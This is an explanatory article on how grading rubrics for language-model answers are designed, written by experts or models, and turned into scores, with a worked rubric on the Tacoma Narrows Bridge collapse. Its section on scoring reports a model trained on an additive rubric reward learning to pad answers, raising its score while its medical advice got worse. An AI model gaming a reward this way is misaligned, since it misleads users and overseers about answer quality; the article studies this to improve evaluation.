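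Some rules apply to the whole rubric. GIM asks its rubric writers to cover the ideal response fully enough that someone could reconstruct it from the rubric, ideally with 5 to 20 items. *Chasing the Tail* suggests that the model under test should fail about half of a rubric's items. This makes sense for comparing or training models, because an item that every answer meets cannot help to rank answers. It makes less sense for deciding whether an answer is safe, because a warning that every current model gives may still be essential, and a rubric without it would not catch a future model that leaves it out.

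### Five formats in use

Real rubrics differ in how many items they have, what verdicts a grader can give and how they treat mistakes:

| | Items per question | Verdict | Weights | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Varies | Met or not met | −10 to +10 | Negative items |
| BiGGen Bench | One criterion | 1 to 5, with each level described | None | Lower levels |
| HelpBench | Varies | Met or not met | 5, 3, 2 or 1, positive or negative | Negative items |
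| ClinConsensus | Exactly 30 | Met or not met | All equal | No separate penalty |
| Yu and colleagues | Depends on the reference answer | Full, partial or no coverage | 3, 2 or 1 | Separate check for contradictions |

Physicians wrote a rubric for each of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. Each item has a label for the quality it checks: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Agnoli and colleagues selected 3,611 English-language questions about health problems to test the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. The rubrics they applied had about 41,000 items, with a median of 12 per question, and about 30% of the items described content to avoid. Although 2,834 questions had eight or more items, 379 had only two or three, and on a rubric that short, a single disputed verdict can change the score considerably.

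*The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) uses a different design for its 765 test questions, which cover 77 tasks ranging from planning to reasoning about what other people think. Each question has its own reference answer, criterion and description of what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. For one question, the criterion is whether the response predicts that Emma will persuade Max not to break a castle by reminding him of an earlier experience. An answer that predicts the persuasion but not the reason can earn a middling score, whereas a met-or-not-met item would force the grader to pass or fail it. But the writer has to describe the difference between a 3 and a 4, and the grader has to recognize that difference in the answer. The single score also doesn't show which part was missing.

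HelpBench's 450 questions come from Reddit posts, which the researchers rephrased to protect the people who wrote them. Each rubric item has a weight from 1, for information that matters slightly, to 5, for information that is extremely important to include or exclude. With so few weights, the writer doesn't have to decide whether a fact deserves 6 points or 7. The researchers also add shared items on tone, relevance and presentation to every rubric. In the rubric on destroying files, these make up 6 of the 14 items and 13 of the 43 available points.

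Zheng and colleagues settled on 30 items for each of their 2,500 cases after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. Rubrics with too few items missed essential content, while those with too many covered minor details. Only about 42% of the items appear in just one case, although the paper calls them case-specific. Others come from a bank of 73 shared criteria on matters such as safety and communication. Rubrics for simple cases use proportionally more of these shared criteria, which may be because a simple case has less content of its own to fill the fixed 30 items.

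All 30 items count equally, so a missed safety check lowers the score no more than a lapse in communication. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. They also had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers, which met only 10.2 of the 30 items on average. The physicians may have written briefly or left out what seemed obvious to them, but the result shows that a rubric can describe a much fuller answer than a competent professional would normally write. A low score on such a rubric is therefore weak evidence that an answer is bad.

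Yu and colleagues start from a reference answer instead of a list of requirements. A language model splits the reference into scoring points and gives each point $i$ a weight $w_i$ of 3 if it is critical, 2 if it is moderately important and 1 if it is minor. The judge then gives each point a coverage value $m_i$, which is 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. It also records a value $p_i$, which is 1 if the answer contradicts the point and 0 if it doesn't. The framework turns these into two scores:

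$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad \text{penalty} = \frac{\sum_i p_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a reference answer has a critical point with a weight of 3, a moderate one with a weight of 2 and a minor one with a weight of 1. An answer covers the critical point fully and the moderate one partly, and contradicts the minor one. Its alignment is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 0.67, and its penalty is 1/6, or 0.17. Allowing a verdict of partial coverage seems to be useful. When Yu and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation between alignment and GPT-4o's ranking of the answers fell from 0.55 to 0.48 on financial questions, and it also fell on the two other datasets they tested.

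The contradiction check means the writer doesn't have to predict mistakes. A HealthBench physician has to think of the double dose of warfarin before a rubric can penalise it, while Yu and colleagues' judge can flag any statement that conflicts with a scoring point. But the check can't catch mistakes on subjects the reference answer doesn't cover, such as a dangerous recommendation about a drug that the reference never mentions.

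### A rubric for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The question "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse in 1940?" is a good test of these rules because it has a famous wrong answer, resonance. Resonance happens when regular pushes match an object's natural frequency, as when someone pushes a swing at the right moments. On the morning of 7 November, the deck of this new suspension bridge in Washington State was moving up and down in the wind. Shortly after 10 o'clock it began to twist instead, and about an hour later it fell. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, found the resonance explanation in a *New York Times* article published two days after the collapse, and it later appeared in physics textbooks.

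Engineers now mostly attribute the collapse to torsional flutter. As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, which twisted it further. The deck's own motion supplied the rhythm, so the wind didn't need to push in one. The frequencies also count against resonance. The deck twisted about 0.23 times a second, whereas swirls of air would naturally have come off it about once a second, according to *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

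An examiner who knows all this might still write two poor items:

- Correctly explains that the bridge collapsed because of flutter and its bad design. (+5)
- Does not mention resonance. (−4)

The item on flutter and design combines two claims, so graders would disagree about an answer that explains flutter but ignores the design. "Bad design" could refer to almost any fault, and "correctly" leaves the grader to work out the right engineering explanation. A better version would separate the two claims and name the design fault.

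The resonance item is backwards, because an answer that never mentions resonance satisfies it and loses 4 points. Removing "does not" fixes the sign, but "Mentions resonance" would penalise an answer that explains that the resonance story is a myth, or one that correctly attributes the earlier up-and-down motion to resonance. Song, Kim and colleagues simulated the bridge in the wind and found that this motion came from a match between the swirls of air and one of the deck's natural frequencies. Only the later twisting was flutter. The item therefore has to specify which motion it is about.

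The repaired rubric has five items:

| Item | Points | Notes for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies self-excited torsional flutter as the cause of the collapse | +5 | Accept "aeroelastic flutter", or a description of twisting that kept itself going |
| Explains that the deck's own motion drew energy from a steady wind | +3 | The word "steady" is not necessary. Saying only that the twisting fed itself is not enough |
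| Gives the wind speed as about 40 miles per hour (64 km/h or 18 m/s) | +2 | Accept 35 to 45 miles per hour, or the equivalent |
| Names the shallow, solid girders along the deck as a weakness | +2 | Either "shallow" or "solid" is enough |
| Attributes the destructive twisting, or the collapse itself, to simple resonance | −4 | Not met if the answer rejects this explanation, or applies it only to the earlier up-and-down motion |

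The notes on the two flutter items keep them distinct. One item accepts either the word "flutter" or a description of it, so an answer that explains the whole mechanism without using the word doesn't lose the most valuable item. But a description such as "the twisting fed itself" could then count for both items, so the item on energy also requires the answer to say that the energy came from the wind.

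That requirement needs careful wording, because even a respectable source can be unclear on the point. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, published by Washington State's transport department, says that once flutter began, the forces on the bridge came from the deck's own motion and no longer from the wind. A model that repeated this would meet the item on flutter but not the one on energy. The simulation supports the stricter wording, because the twisting stopped growing when Song, Kim and colleagues removed the wind partway through.

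For the wind speed, the range matters more than the exact figure. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* gives sustained winds of 38 miles per hour early that morning and 42 by 10 o'clock, while the simulation used 18 metres per second (about 40 miles per hour). An item that required exactly 42 would fail good answers that relied on other sources. Requiring only "a strong wind" would be too loose, since the bridge had stayed steady in winds of more than 50 miles per hour that autumn, according to another WSDOT page.

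The girder item names two properties, shallow and solid, so it breaks the rule of one claim per item unless the judge is told to accept either. The girders were solid plates 8 feet (2.4 metres) deep, about 1/350 of the length of the main span. Their shallowness made the deck flexible, and their solid sides blocked the wind. An examiner in an engineering course might split these into two items. For a general question, the answer only needs to identify the girders.

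WSDOT describes how a band holding one of the main cables slipped just before the twisting began, which helped to unbalance the deck. The rubric leaves this out, so mentioning it earns no points, but an examiner interested in the sequence of events could add an item for it.

It is harder to decide how to grade answers that reject flutter for a serious reason. Some researchers have argued that the structure of the bridge alone can turn large up-and-down movements into twisting. Song, Kim and colleagues found that the twisting began at about a hundredth of the energy this would require, which favours flutter, but WSDOT notes that experts still disagree about parts of the explanation. As it stands, the rubric would give a well-argued structural answer no points for its main claim. The examiner could add a note accepting that claim, but would need to know about the dispute.

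## Who writes the rubrics, and can a language model do it?

The Tacoma Narrows rubric depended on its writer's knowledge of the collapse. Developers get such knowledge into rubrics in three main ways: experts write them, people and models write them together, or a model writes them alone. Chen and colleagues divide the field similarly in their survey. An expert may need 15 minutes or more to write one rubric, while a model can produce one for about two cents, so developers have a strong reason to hope that models can write good rubrics.

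### Experts write and other experts review

Six researchers, each with more than ten years' experience in digital privacy, safety and security, wrote the rubrics for HelpBench. For each question, one of them drafted the factual items from their own knowledge, official support pages, other online sources and sometimes their own tests. A second expert on the topic then reviewed the draft with the drafter, which often led to further research and extensive changes. The team also compared rubrics for similar questions, so that answers to two victims of the same kind of scam would earn points for the same advice. Finally, the drafter used the rubric to grade a language model's answer, a second researcher checked the grading, and the two resolved every disagreement.

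Meiklejohn and colleagues let drafters start from a rubric written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and showed them two answers that models had given to the question. Seeing real answers helps a writer anticipate mistakes, but the rubric may then fit those answers too closely. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed annotators only the question, although each of the 1,147 questions comes with two answers and a human preference between them. Two annotators wrote rubrics independently, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only the items on which the two agreed. This removes idiosyncratic items, but also good items that only one annotator thought of.

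Some teams also test the finished rubric. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in law, consulting and investment banking, experts wrote an ideal output for each task and graded it against their own rubric. If the output failed an item, either the item was wrong or the output wasn't ideal. For *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, an independent expert marked every item "agree" or "disagree" and agreed with 93.9% of them. This suggests that the items are sound, but it is little evidence that the rubrics are complete, because it is easier to approve a sensible item than to notice a missing one.

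Expert-written rubrics have faults too. *Rubricon* uses several expert-written sets as a standard for its generated rubrics, but it excludes the chemistry questions from one set, ProfBench, because some items were vague and the demands for numerical precision were inconsistent. It also reports that the answers physicians wrote for HealthBench do not score highly on HealthBench's rubrics.

Published costs of writing rubrics vary widely. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, had three experts work on each question in turn and paid each of them $44.10 to $73.50 for the reference answer and rubric. Its 872 questions cost about $154,000, or $177 each. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, which is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's model o3 wrote 823 rubrics for about $14 in total.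 The lawyers' figure is much higher than the clinicians' partly because it includes the reference answers and three rounds of work.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) compares its two experts, who needed several weeks, with the 262 physicians who contributed to HealthBench over 11 months. But its experts were validating a list of criteria shared across questions, such as whether the response suggests seeing a healthcare provider. Much of the reduction in expert work therefore comes from not writing separate criteria for each question.

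### People and models share the work

BiGGen Bench began with hand-written questions and rubrics. Eighteen of the co-authors wrote most of them, and native speakers of ten languages wrote the multilingual ones. The lead author corrected them and removed 23 tasks whose questions were mostly confusing or too easy. That left 385 questions, five for each of 77 tasks.

Kim and colleagues then used GPT-4 to double the number of questions. They gave it the hand-written examples for a task, had it write five candidates for each new question, and kept the candidate least similar in meaning to the existing ones. Two co-authors who had not written the question then checked whether it fitted the task, was hard enough, and had a good reference answer and rubric. The team revised a question if one checker objected and dropped it if both did. They dropped only five of the 770 questions, leaving 765.

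The figure of five rejections in 770 leaves out the drafts that people repaired, so it understates how often GPT-4's drafts were flawed. GPT-4 also wrote both the questions and the rubrics, so it could stick to questions it was able to grade, which a model can't do when it writes a rubric for someone else's question.

More often, people supply the question and a model drafts the rubric. For *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubric items from the question and an expert's reference answer. An expert turned the draft into detailed criteria, at least one other expert reviewed them, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on editing PowerPoint files, needed about 150 hours of human work to correct model-drafted rubrics. Six experts revised the rubrics, then swapped files to review each other's revisions.

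The PPT-Eval team also tested some of the rubrics by having annotators make two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, with some attempts making no progress and others getting further. The team compared each attempt's rubric score with the score it should have received, then fixed the problems they found. This kind of test can reveal a missing rubric item because a bad attempt will score too high, while a reviewer who only reads the rubric may not notice the omission.

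Human review also covers less than the reported totals may suggest. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts examined a pool of 32,274 items and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight. Of the 406 tasks in the final benchmark, 394 have some expert feedback on record and 12 were reviewed only by a model. The developers changed tasks and rubrics after the review without having people check them again, so some experts approved wording that has since changed.

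People did less of the work on the rubrics in *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025). For each of 1,000 writing requests, Claude 3.7 wrote five criteria, each with a name, a description and an explanation of what different scores mean. Human annotators confirmed that the criteria were reasonable and harmless. The criteria are set before grading and are the same for every answer to a request, although the paper calls them "dynamic".

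Grading with these criteria matched human judgments 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for two fixed sets of criteria. This is encouraging because a model wrote the criteria. But Claude 3.7 also supplied the scores used to train the benchmark's judge, and two versions of Claude 3.7 came top of the paper's ranking. They may have been the best writers, but a model is also likely to do well on a test based on its own standards for good writing, and a check for reasonableness would not detect this.

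### How a model writes a rubric alone

In the simplest method, the model gets only the question and instructions for writing rubric items. More elaborate methods give it additional material to work from.

Given a new question, RubricRAG searches a collection of questions that already have human-written rubrics, finds the most similar ones and adds their rubrics to the prompt as examples. The "domain knowledge retrieval" in its full title refers to retrieving these rubrics, not medical guidelines or other documents. The method therefore needs a field in which experts have already written many rubrics.

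*Rubricon* instead tests and revises its own drafts. It starts with sample answers to the question, five from a strong model (GPT-5.1 in the experiments) and three from a weak one (Llama 3.1 8B), and then goes through three stages:

1. **Generate.** GPT-5.1 writes five rubrics. A judge grades the sample answers with each, and the system keeps the rubric whose items best separate the strong model's answers from the weak model's.
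2. **Add.** The system takes useful items from the four rejected rubrics and checks that every explicit requirement in the question has an item. GPT-5.1 then writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might let through, and an answer meant to satisfy every item. A separate reviewer, also a model, sees these answers without the rubric and lists what is wrong or missing. Any problem that the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new item.
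3. **Prune.** The system deletes items that the weak model's answers meet clearly more often than the strong model's, and items that an evasive answer could satisfy.

The adding and pruning stages then run a second time. The deliberately bad answers help to foresee the mistakes a rubric should penalise, which human writers also find difficult. The method's weakness is that it assumes GPT-5.1's answers are better. If GPT-5.1 shares a common misconception that the weak model happens to avoid, the system may delete the item that would have caught the mistake.

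A rubric can also be written during grading, when the mistakes are already visible. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares two answers, describes how they differ and writes criteria about those differences. A fixed guideline sets which kinds of criteria matter most and which failures are unacceptable. The rubric therefore leaves out points that both answers cover. However, no expert can review the criteria before use, and the criteria may differ between pairs of answers to the same question.

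### Does a generated rubric resemble an expert's?

Researchers test generated rubrics in two ways. One is to compare a rubric with an expert's rubric for the same question, looking at either their items or the scores that the same answers receive under each. The other is to check whether the better of two answers scores higher under the generated rubric. A rubric may pass one test and fail the other. It could contain nearly all of an expert's items but lack the one that separates two particular answers, or it could rank those answers correctly because of an item the expert didn't list.

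Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, used both tests. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions. A smaller model then rated how close each generated item was in meaning to the physicians' items, and a judge graded the same answers with both sets of rubrics:

| How the model wrote the rubric | Similarity to physicians' items (0 to 1) | Spearman's correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics |
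|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| With 20 random examples | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| After fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| With 20 similar examples (RubricRAG) | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Similar examples helped the most on both measures, though the gains in similarity were small. The fine-tuned model evidently learned the physicians' phrasing more than their content. Its rubrics were closer to the physicians' in wording, but further in meaning, than rubrics written from the question alone.

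One question shows practical medical knowledge that the physicians' rubric includes and the model's lacks. A woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric and the one the model wrote from the question alone both reward advice to transfer her to a better-equipped hospital and to look for danger signs. The physicians' rubric also rewards telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out first and to massage the uterus if she bleeds heavily after the birth, and it deducts points for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour cannot perform on herself. The model's rubric has none of these three items, and neither does the RubricRAG version, although it is more practical about transport.

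The rubric written from the question alone also has five items, out of ten, that carry negative points but mistakenly describe good behaviour instead of faults, such as not downplaying the urgency. These five add up to −17 and the other five to +17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero. RubricRAG's version has only one such item.

This mistake probably affected many of the questions. The answers scored an average of −0.04 with the rubrics written from the question alone and 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics. The average was 0.40 when the model was given random examples to write from, so any set of examples seems to have been enough to teach it how negative points work. The rise in correlation from 0.47 with random examples to 0.55 with similar ones is the better measure of what retrieval adds.

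Similarity was lower on HealthBench's "hard" subset, at 0.47 for rubrics written from the question alone and 0.52 for RubricRAG. A separate count treated two items as matching if their similarity exceeded a set threshold. By that count, RubricRAG reduced the share of physicians' items that the rubric missed from 56% to 41%. Retrieval therefore helps with specialist questions, but the rubrics still omit many of the physicians' requirements.

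Rubricon used a stronger model and a harder comparison, in which a judge graded answers by eight models, some of them newer than GPT-5.1, with both the generated and the expert rubrics. It measured how similarly the two kinds of rubric ranked the eight answers, averaged over four sets of questions with expert rubrics: HealthBench, PRBench, ProfBench and a set on everyday consumer tasks. The correlation was 0.36 for the best single draft, 0.41 after one round of refinement and 0.43 after two. The best competing method reached 0.39.

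Pooling all five drafts gave 0.40, but the pooled rubrics averaged 103 items, compared with 32 for Rubricon's. This suggests that adding items helps, and that selecting them helps too. It is hard to judge 0.43 without knowing how closely the rankings would match if two experts wrote separate rubrics for the same question.

Rubricon's correlation was highest on PRBench's finance and law questions, at 0.52, and lowest on HealthBench and the consumer tasks, at about 0.39 on each, so it did not simply drop on specialist subjects. But on PRBench the model also received an expert's step-by-step reasoning for each question, which may have helped. The correlation of a competing method, which uses a model trained to write rubrics, rose from 0.23 to 0.35 on PRBench when the model received expert reasoning and sample answers along with the question.

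Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi ask a similar question about criteria shared by a whole task. In *Learning to Judge* (2026), they had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, write five to eight criteria for each of four datasets, and then counted how many of the distinct criteria matched human ones. Averaging the published percentages over the five models, with and without examples, gives these figures:

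| Dataset | Criteria that matched human ones |
|---|---|
| General requests to a chatbot (HelpSteer2) | 88% |
| Casual conversation (USR) | 86% |
| Summaries of biomedical articles (SumPubMed) | 68% |
| Summaries of news articles (SummEval) | 55% |

The paper's own figures are worse for news summaries than for biomedical summaries, although it describes the biomedical ones as the worst case because they need specialist knowledge. The high percentages are also little evidence of whether a model could write items for one question, because a model that writes "coherence" and "relevance" will match many human lists without knowing anything about the text.

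The problem with specialist text is clearer in how the models applied the criteria. When several models scored conversations with criteria written by Llama, their intraclass correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81 on every criterion, but on biomedical summaries it never exceeded 0.19. The criteria may not have been the cause, because even with human-written criteria, the models' scores for biomedical summaries correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30, compared with about 0.8 for conversations. Siro and colleagues show that these judges could not assess biomedical summaries reliably with general criteria, whether a model or people wrote them. This fits the earlier argument that a criterion such as "accuracy" leaves the judge to supply the knowledge.

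### Does it pick the better answer?

RubricBench was built for this test. Each judge chose between two answers in three ways: without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human preference, where guessing would give 50%:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 47 | 73 |
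| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 58 | 85 |
| GPT-5.1 | 52 | 55 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 58 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57 | 60 | 83 |

The same model did far better with a human-written rubric than with a generated one, so the judges could evidently follow a good rubric but could not write one. The gap between human and generated rubrics was 22 to 28 points for every judge in the table. It was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, but stronger models did not consistently have smaller gaps. Models released since then may do better.

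The gap is large partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the questions. They kept pairs of answers that would mislead a careless judge, for example because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted or more confident. They also kept pairs on which judge models had made several reasoning errors. This selection lowers the scores of judges without human help, which is why some of them did worse than guessing. On ordinary pairs, generated rubrics would probably do much better, and human rubrics would have less room to improve on them. Still, the test shows that generated rubrics do little to prevent errors in the cases where judges most need help.

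When the researchers compared individual items, they found that generated rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the human items, depending on the method, and that between 54% and 76% of the generated items matched no human one. They call these unmatched items hallucinations, but some may be sensible requirements that the annotators didn't think essential. Methods that covered more of the human items didn't always perform better. CheckEval covered the most, but DeepSeek picked the preferred answer 54% of the time when judging with its rubrics and 58% of the time with those from OpenRubrics, which covered fewer.

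Refinement had brought *Rubricon*'s scores closer to those from expert rubrics, but on the same pairs it picked the preferred answer only 59.8% of the time, barely more than the 59.3% for a general-purpose coding agent that the researchers had left to write rubrics in its own way. The 59.8% also excludes about half of the comparisons, those in which the two answers' scores were within 0.10 of each other.

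RubricRAG picked the better answer more often than the simpler prompts did, but on a much easier task. Physicians wrote the good answers, and a model wrote the bad ones by following rubrics from unrelated questions. A grader could identify many of the bad answers with a rubric that only checked whether the answer was on topic.

### Typical faults of generated rubrics

A model often turns the request into a list of requirements and misses those the user left unstated. In one RubricBench example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB in "all the cases". No program could realistically do that, so the human rubric requires the answer to say so and to state which cases the code covers. The generated rubric requires full coverage anyway and adds requirements that weren't in the request, including a particular software library. It therefore scores an answer that falsely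 claims to handle every case above one that admits its limits.

The requirements missing from the rubric in the labour example were medical, but noticing many others takes no specialist training. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks, even though the user doesn't mention them. The most serious omissions concerned safety. On RubricBench's safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer 25% to 29% of the time with generated rubrics and about 90% of the time with human ones. The human rubrics included items on when a model should refuse. Without such an item, a rubric can reward the answer that complies most fully with a harmful request.

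Zhang and colleagues rated a sample of rubric items for how strict they were and how much the question needed them. About 14% of the model-generated items were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8% of the human-written ones.

A model that writes a rubric can build its own errors into it. In one RubricBench example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model-generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalises one that asks. A model that would have guessed a rate is unlikely to write an item against guessing. Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve this, because the judge still follows the first model's rubric.

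Refinement can also introduce mistakes. In an example from Rubricon, a user's friend has severe throat swelling after eating peanuts, and the user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough. The first draft's ranking of the eight models' answers had a correlation of 0.61 with the ranking from the physicians' rubric, but this fell to 0.42 after the adding stage. One of the new items required the answer not to state with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did state this with certainty, and the physicians' rubric scored its answer higher than the more guarded one from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pruning is meant to remove such items, and it did improve the rankings slightly across the four sets of questions.

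### Remedies

Having the model try again does not help much. In RubricBench, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it wrote for a question, and GPT-4o-mini got slightly worse. Asking the models to revise their rubrics made almost no difference either. Rubricon's refinement matched expert rubrics better, probably because it used the scores of real answers as well as the model's evaluation of its own rubrics.

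Examples clearly helped Qwen3-14B in RubricRAG, but Rubricon found no improvement from adding expert rubrics from other tasks to the prompt. The paper suggests that its detailed instructions had already covered what examples could teach, and that tasks in the same dataset may differ too much for one task's rubric to help with another. The small model with short instructions in RubricRAG had more to learn from examples than GPT-5.1 with the long instructions in Rubricon.

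Duplicate items were hard to remove. Rubricon's developers had models check for them several times. Deleting every item flagged by any check removed distinct requirements, while deleting only those flagged by every check left duplicates behind. The developers also compared sample answers with an expert's reference answer and turned the differences into new items. The resulting rubrics required the expert's particular choices, a problem that also arises when judges grade against reference answers.

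Rubricon recommends that experts always review generated rubrics, and expects this to be much quicker than writing them from scratch. But a reviewer of a long, plausible draft may correct its items without noticing missing requirements, which are the most damaging fault. In RubricBench, Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer 75% of the time when given only two items chosen at random from the human rubric, against 58% with a full rubric it had written itself. An expert with only a few minutes might therefore improve grading more by writing down the two or three essential requirements before looking at the model's draft.

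## How do item verdicts become a score?

One answer to the question about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge is fluent: "A wind of about 40 miles per hour pushed the bridge at its natural frequency, as a singer can shatter a glass, until resonance tore it apart. Its shallow, solid girders caught the wind." A second is terse: "Torsional flutter. The deck's own twisting drew energy from the wind, so it kept growing."

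A grading program sends the judge the question, an answer and a rubric item (or, in some systems, all the items at once). The judge returns a verdict and a short reason. The program then adds up the points assigned to each item the answer met.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present an open-source grading framework that requires a reason for every verdict, so a person can check disputed ones. They warn, however, that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation that doesn't show how the model reached its verdict.

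A negative item describes a fault and carries a penalty when it is met, so a judge that marks it "not met" to express disapproval would mistakenly prevent the penalty. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, therefore tell their judge to mark a negative item as met only when the undesirable behaviour is present.

With correct verdicts, the two answers score as follows:

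| Item | Points | Fluent answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torsional flutter | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Energy from the wind | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Wind speed | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Girders | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Blames resonance | −4 | Met | Not met |
| **Total out of 12** | | **0** | **8** |

If the judge misses the resonance fault, the fluent answer's score rises from 0 to 4 out of 12, so one wrong verdict shifts it by a third of the scale.

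### The HealthBench formula

HealthBench scores answers in this way, and Shi and colleagues set out the calculation. Write $w_j$ for the points of item $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one answer is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

and the score for a model over $N$ questions is

$$S = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)$$

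where "clip" replaces a negative result with 0 and a result above 1 with 1.

The denominator contains only the positive points, so a perfect answer, which earns all of them and has none of the faults, scores exactly 1. Dividing also makes questions comparable, since a rubric worth 60 points would otherwise count five times as much as one worth 12. The drawback is that a question with two items counts as much as one with thirty, even though each verdict affects the two-item question's score far more.

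The formula clips only after averaging, so a single answer can score below zero. An answer that blames resonance and says nothing else useful scores −4/12, or −0.33. Averaging that with the terse answer's 0.67 gives 0.17. Rao and Callison-Burch clip each answer's score before averaging, which would give 0.33 because the harmful answer would count the same as a blank one. Clipping after averaging lets a harmful answer cancel some of the credit for good answers. Studies that report "the rubric score" may have used either method.

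If a rubric contained only faults, the score's denominator would be zero. In this case, Autorubric starts the score at 1 and subtracts the fraction of the total penalty points that the answer incurs.

*Rubrics as Rewards* avoids negative points by wording faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and divides by the total points of all the items. If the resonance item became "Does not blame resonance", worth 4 points, the total would be 16. The terse answer would score 12/16, or 0.75, and the fluent one 4/16, or 0.25. The order of the answers stays the same because every answer gains 4 points on the old scale. But a blank answer would now also score 0.25, so a model could earn credit on every question without answering.

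### Can minor points make up for a major mistake?

When points are added up, points earned on one item can make up for points lost on another. If the examiner included four more one-point items in the rubric, on the date, the length of the bridge and similar details, the fluent answer could get 4 out of 16 without explaining the collapse any better. The table compares adding points with two stricter rules. It also shows what happens if the judge makes one mistake, either missing the fault in the fluent answer or failing to recognise flutter in the terse one.

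| Rule | Fluent | Fluent, fault missed | Terse | Terse, flutter missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the points | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Check mandatory items first | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Require everything | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

**Mandatory items.** The second row uses the scoring rule from *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks. An answer that fails any mandatory item scores zero. Otherwise it earns 0.40, plus up to 0.35 for "good-to-have" items and up to 0.25 for "ideal" ones. In this example, naming flutter and not blaming resonance are mandatory, the energy source is good to have, and the wind speed and girders are ideal. The terse answer earns 0.40 + 0.35, or 0.75.

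The rule exists because some mistakes make the rest of the work worthless. A financial model with the wrong discount rate is useless however well its author explains it. The rule also protects the grade from some wrong verdicts, since the fluent answer fails for not naming flutter even when the judge overlooks the resonance. But the terse answer now loses all its points if the judge wrongly fails it on a mandatory item. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) softens the rule slightly by allowing partial verdicts. One failed essential item still reduces the reward to zero, but an answer that only partly meets one essential item can keep its points.

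The best evidence that adding up points can cause harm comes from training, where a model learns to produce whatever scores well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with an additive rubric score as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria about whether an answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

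The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring the change in reward. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. Training with these groups recovered about a third of the loss on the physician criteria.

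A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers on both measures, so the fall is not a direct clinical finding. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, which makes the fall more credible. The problem should be milder when the rubric is used only to grade answers from models that never trained on it, because those models have had no chance to learn which points are easy to earn.

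Changing the weights alone seems to matter much less. *From Structure to Validity* kept the items and the judge's verdicts the same and compared four ways of weighting and grouping them. With two judges, the scores ordered between 71.3% and 73.3% of answer pairs correctly. The comparison did not include rules that let one failure decide the whole grade, so it is compatible with the training result. An examiner's time is probably better spent deciding whether any item is essential than choosing between 4 and 5 points for an item.

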